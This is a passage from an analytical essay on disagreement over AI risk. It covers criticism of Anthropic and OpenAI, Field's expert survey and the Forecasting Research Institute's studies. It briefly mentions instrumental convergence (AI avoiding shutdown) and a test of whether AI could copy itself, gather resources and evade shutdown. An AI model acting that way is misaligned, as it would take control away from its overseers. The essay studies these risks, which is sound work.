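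The signatories include Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on reasoning under uncertainty, and the physicist Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for years for a pause in AI development. They also include people who want AI to advance faster, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long doubted that AI will destroy humanity. These people can hardly share one view of the danger, but they can all believe that Anthropic's conduct does not match its warnings, whether or not the warnings are true. The list of names is therefore good evidence that the signatories distrust Anthropic, but poor evidence of how dangerous its models are.

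A longer explanation of Anthropic's safeguards would not answer the charge. Defenders of a company that gives up a promise to pause usually argue that stopping alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals. That argument is partly factual and very hard to test, and critics who accept it may still object that the company made a commitment when keeping it was easy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to restrain all the leading developers together. His essay from the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes mandatory outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He addresses the critics' worry about self-improving AI without admitting that Anthropic acted badly. As with Cumbria's right to withdraw from the search for a waste site, a legally binding promise would probably do more to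 reassure critics than a better account of the company's intentions.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October 2026, calling its culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

The first part of that reply concedes that the controls could be stronger, and the second disputes a fact. Neither suggests that Robinson was uninformed, which would have been hard to argue because Robinson was in charge of telling the public how safe the models were. Robinson had local knowledge of how OpenAI worked. Outsiders lack that knowledge, so it is hard for them to judge who is right. An employee who leaves has seen only part of a large company, and colleagues who stayed may have seen something different or may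 have had more to lose by leaving. An independently checked list of launches that OpenAI had delayed for safety reasons would be better evidence than either side's description.

### Are sceptics of AI risk uninformed?

People who worry about AI sometimes use the deficit explanation too, saying that colleagues who doubt the danger have not learned the basic arguments. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is the main evidence for this view ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). Field asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with AI safety ideas and what they thought of common arguments and objections.

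The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts. Field concluded that communication about AI safety should begin by establishing clear concepts, which is the deficit model's usual remedy.

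The link may well be real, but the survey cannot show that unfamiliarity causes low concern. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety than people who think the fear is silly. Working among people who worry about AI could also produce both the concern and the vocabulary, since those people invented most of the terms. An expert may also have considered and rejected an idea without knowing its name. A better test would teach the concepts to some sceptical experts, chosen at random, and compare their views with those of the rest some months later.

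Field's own figures show that people can be concerned without knowing the concepts. In the same survey, 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Even if everyone who had heard of instrumental convergence was among them, at least 57 percent of the sample agreed without having heard of it. But the statement is easy to agree with, and few of the researchers in UCL's much larger survey named extinction as their greatest worry.

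### When both sides had weeks to explain

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, came closer to testing whether explanation works. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), it brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The 11 concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. For eight weeks in 2023, both groups read background material, exchanged arguments and looked for questions that might settle the matter.

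They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. The table gives each group's median.

| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, before the discussions | 25% | 0.1% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, after the discussions | 20% | 0.12% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

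Almost all of the movement came from the concerned group, which lowered its estimate by five percentage points, but its median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that either side had misunderstood the other's arguments or failed to engage with them. This counts against a deficit explanation of either side's view, because each had every chance to supply what the other was missing.

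The groups also did not differ much over what would happen by 2030. The best short-term question they found was whether independent testers would conclude before then that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty.

Most of the remaining disagreement was about the longer term and the participants' general outlook. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that people would respond to warning signs, and that an unprecedented claim needs very strong evidence. The concerned group found it plausible that a more capable species of machine would displace humans, and saw no reason to demand extra proof of it. The last row of the table shows how much timing mattered, because the two groups were fairly close on whether AI would do severe harm (extinction, a large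 fall in population or very low well-being) within 1,000 years.

This is still strictly a factual disagreement about what AI will do by 2100, but neither side knows the answer.

The study was small, and the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so ordinary sceptics might be easier to persuade. It also had no comparison group that skipped the discussions, so the concerned group's five-point drop could have happened without the discussions.

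The sceptical side did underestimate AI's progress in mathematics. In 2022 the same institute had asked 169 superforecasters and experts for predictions about AI and other risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares some of these with events. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. AI did so in July 2025. Both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters more so. Anyone who dismissed the danger because AI was advancing slowly should have reconsidered by now. But the sceptics in the 2024 study mostly had other reasons, such as confidence that people would notice a threat and act in time, and faster progress in mathematics is little evidence against those.
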